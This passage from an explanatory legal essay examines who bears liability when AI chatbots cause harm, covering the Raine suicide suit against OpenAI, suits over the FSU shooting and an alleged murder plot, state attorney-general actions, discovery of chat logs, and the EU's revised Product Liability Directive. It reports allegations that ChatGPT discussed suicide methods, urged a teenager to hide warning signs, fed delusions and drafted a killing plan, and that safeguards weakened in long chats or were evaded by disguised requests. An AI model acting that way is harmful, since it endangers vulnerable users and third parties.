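| 60% | $62 | $0 | $0 |

A court might also apply the reduction only to the first charge, since the customer's skimming had little to do with the missing summary at T6. The customer would then recover $64 + $75 = $139.

These sums illustrate the rule but are a less reliable guide to how a case would turn out. Comparative fault applies mainly to claims about negligence and defective products, and it matters much more when somebody is hurt than when the loss is purely financial. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and under contract law a charge is usually either owed or not.

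### The Raine case

Trout and colleagues write that the worst AI incidents have grown more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. One of those suits concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care.

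The Raines allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son, urged him to hide a warning sign from his family, and offered to draft a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped a conversation. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

Much of the Raines' argument concerns decisions OpenAI made before or outside the conversations. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced a rule to refuse discussions of self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation. They also allege that its rules required ChatGPT to assume good intentions and forbade it to ask users to clarify their intent, while still requiring it to refuse requests for help with suicide. If they are right, the earliest fault lies in the instructions, as it did when the airline gave its two booking agents contradictory orders, and a trace that starts with the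 user's first message would miss it.

The Raines cite OpenAI's own test results to show that the company could have foreseen the danger. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in tests with longer dialogues. They also cite a statement from the day they sued, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safety training may "degrade" in long conversations. OpenAI published the lower score in August 2025, so the score doesn't by itself prove what the company knew when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, but it does make it harder to argue that the weakness was a rare anomaly.

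OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. In a passage of the filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argues that Adam's own "misuse" of ChatGPT was at least part of the cause. The news-summary service Particle.news reports, in *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, that OpenAI also raised comparative fault and Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

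The misuse defence depends partly on OpenAI's terms of use, which, as the company points out, prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm and require parental consent for users under 18. Under the terms alone, Adam would have been the first to depart from acceptable use, as soon as he asked for prohibited help. But that wouldn't settle the case, because California's standard jury instructions treat misuse as a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. A distressed teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide doesn't seem extraordinary, and OpenAI had written rules for such conversations.

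The defence is more plausible as an argument for reducing damages or as part of the argument about causation. Even then, a jury would normally compare Adam's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person of his age, not with the terms of use. Courts have often treated suicide as an intervening act, but there are exceptions, and the Raines argue that ChatGPT helped bring about Adam's suicide.

### Two readings of the same logs

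The Raines and OpenAI rely on the same chats. The figures in the first two rows come from the Raines' complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, and from OpenAI's answer.

| In the logs | The Raines' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam that OpenAI's system flagged | The company had enough warning to intervene | His risk factors existed before he used ChatGPT |
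| ChatGPT's replies | They mentioned suicide 1,275 times and encouraged him | They directed him to help more than 100 times |
| Requests that got past the safeguards | The design was weak in a foreseeable way | He disguised his intentions and broke the terms |

The 1,275 mentions and the 100 referrals are compatible. A reply that gives a suicide hotline number also mentions suicide, so the larger count may include helpful messages. But 100 good replies don't excuse a dangerous one that came later. Neither count shows what Adam had just written or what he did next, so the messages have to be read in order, as in the research on delusional conversations.

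The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's argument that Adam disguised his intentions to get around ChatGPT's warnings. An investigator would want to know whether Adam thought of the disguise himself, what information ChatGPT already had about him, and whether a careful reader would have believed the disguise. The investigator could answer the first two questions fairly well from the trace, unless Adam got the idea somewhere else.

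### When the victim never used the chatbot

In other cases the plaintiff took no part in the conversation. A woman sued OpenAI in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, a widow whose husband died in the attack told the court that the constitutional protection of free speech doesn't cover OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

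The logs could show what the gunman told ChatGPT. But whether OpenAI "knew" about his plan is partly a legal question, because its software may have processed a message that no employee read. An automatic warning that staff ignored would be stronger evidence of knowledge than an unread chat.

James Gates, of North Carolina, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to murder him. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he alleges that the chatbot fuelled her delusions about him and then wrote a "personalized plan" for the killing. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that he survived an alleged poisoning last year and is suing OpenAI and Altman on nine causes of action. The newspaper dates the filing to early November 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list it among suits filed in San Francisco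 on 14 October. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*.

Showing that the user departed first helps OpenAI less here than it might in Raine. Gates didn't write the messages, so OpenAI can't point to his own carelessness in them to reduce his compensation. It could still argue that his wife's alleged crime was an intervening act, or that she should bear most of the responsibility. But when a user describes a planned crime more openly, the user is more clearly to blame and the company has a harder time arguing that the crime was unforeseeable.

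### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states cite chats that allegedly encouraged delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI responds that it has built protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

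These claims depend much less on whether the user or the AI broke a particular conversation. A state can compare OpenAI's public promises with the product's general behaviour, without proving that a specific reply caused a death. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's office claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and bases everything else on "information and belief". Logs would still matter because they are better evidence of how often the alleged harms occur than a few shocking transcripts.

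### Rulings up to December 2026

The California suits are still at an early stage. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 of them and paused them until a trial judge took over. By 1 December, 33 were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, says the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. There seems to have been no verdict against OpenAI in these cases by then.

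A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If the courts agree, the strict liability claims would fail but the negligence claims would remain. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, concerned a 14-year-old user of the companion app Character.AI who died by suicide, and a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed where they were about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

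Other rulings have been narrower. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop a federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Allowing a suit to continue doesn't mean the court has found its allegations true.

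### When one side holds the logs

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the Raines' original complaint used "selective portions" of Adam's chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the judge could read them but the public couldn't. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

Full transcripts are a good way to counter selective quotation, but they don't include the company's records of moderation scores, internal tests and design decisions. The Raines allege, for example, that OpenAI's moderation system rated the self-harm risk of the last image their son uploaded at 0%. A family with every message might still lack such records.

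A victim's relatives may not have the messages. In December 2025, Adams's estate alleged that OpenAI had refused to provide Soelberg's full chat history. American courts can order a company to disclose relevant records before trial, a process called discovery. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) warns that a defendant may win on the law and still face extensive discovery into its design decisions and testing.

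Such orders can be broad. In a copyright case, a New York magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that most were irrelevant and that the order threatened users' privacy, but a district judge upheld it in January 2026. An injury claim would usually need far fewer conversations, though lawyers might request other users' chats to show that a fault was common.

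A company can't safely delete evidence once it expects a lawsuit. Under the federal rules, if it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. Losing records through carelessness has milder consequences. A customer with signed receipts for the messages would depend much less on these rules.

### The new European rules

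The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which avoids the main American dispute. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover a purely financial loss such as the $155, so a European rebooking customer would rely on contract and consumer law.

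The directive also deals with the problem of who holds the evidence. If an injured person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. The company can ask for evidence from the claimant too, and the court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link, but the court presumes a defect if:

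- the company fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the harm is of a kind that the defect typically causes. It must also presume the defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

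Suppose a health assistant tells a user to double the dose of a medicine, and the user falls ill. The user has a screenshot and a hospital report. If the provider refuses to hand over its logs of the conversation, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. If the illness is a typical result of an overdose, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. The provider could rebut these presumptions by showing that the user edited the screenshot, so an honest provider has a good reason to keep its logs.

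The court can reduce or refuse compensation if the user was also at fault, for instance by ignoring a pharmacist's clear warning. But a third party's role in causing the harm doesn't reduce the provider's liability to the injured person. A victim in Gates's position could therefore recover the full amount from the provider of a defective product, and the provider could try to recover some of it from the attacker. A provider also can't use its terms of use to exclude its liability under the directive.

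The new rules cover only products that a company puts on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. If an assistant changes every few weeks, the parties may dispute whether an update created a new product, so the trace should identify the model version.

The same date is the deadline for EU countries to write the directive into national law, a step called transposition. A claimant generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so the claim depends on the law of the country concerned. If that country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but some of the new presumptions may be unavailable.

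### From finding to liability

| Finding | Likely legal effect |
|---|---|
| The assistant gave false information and the user reasonably relied on it | The operator probably has to compensate the user, as in *Moffatt* |
| The assistant broke an internal rule but told the user the truth | This is evidence of carelessness, but may not be enough for a claim |
| The user made a slip and the system gave no chance to correct it | In most US states, the user can cancel if they report it promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received and have had no benefit |
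| The user broke the terms of use | This may reduce compensation, but is unlikely to defeat an injury claim if the misuse was foreseeable |
| Both sides were careless | The court may divide the loss, though some US states then give the injured person nothing |
| The user harmed someone else | The user is liable, and the provider may be too, depending on duty, foreseeability and defect |
| The fault lay in the design or instructions | The provider or operator may be liable even if the user departed first in the conversation |
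| The trace doesn't settle it | The claimant usually loses for lack of proof, unless other evidence or a legal presumption helps |
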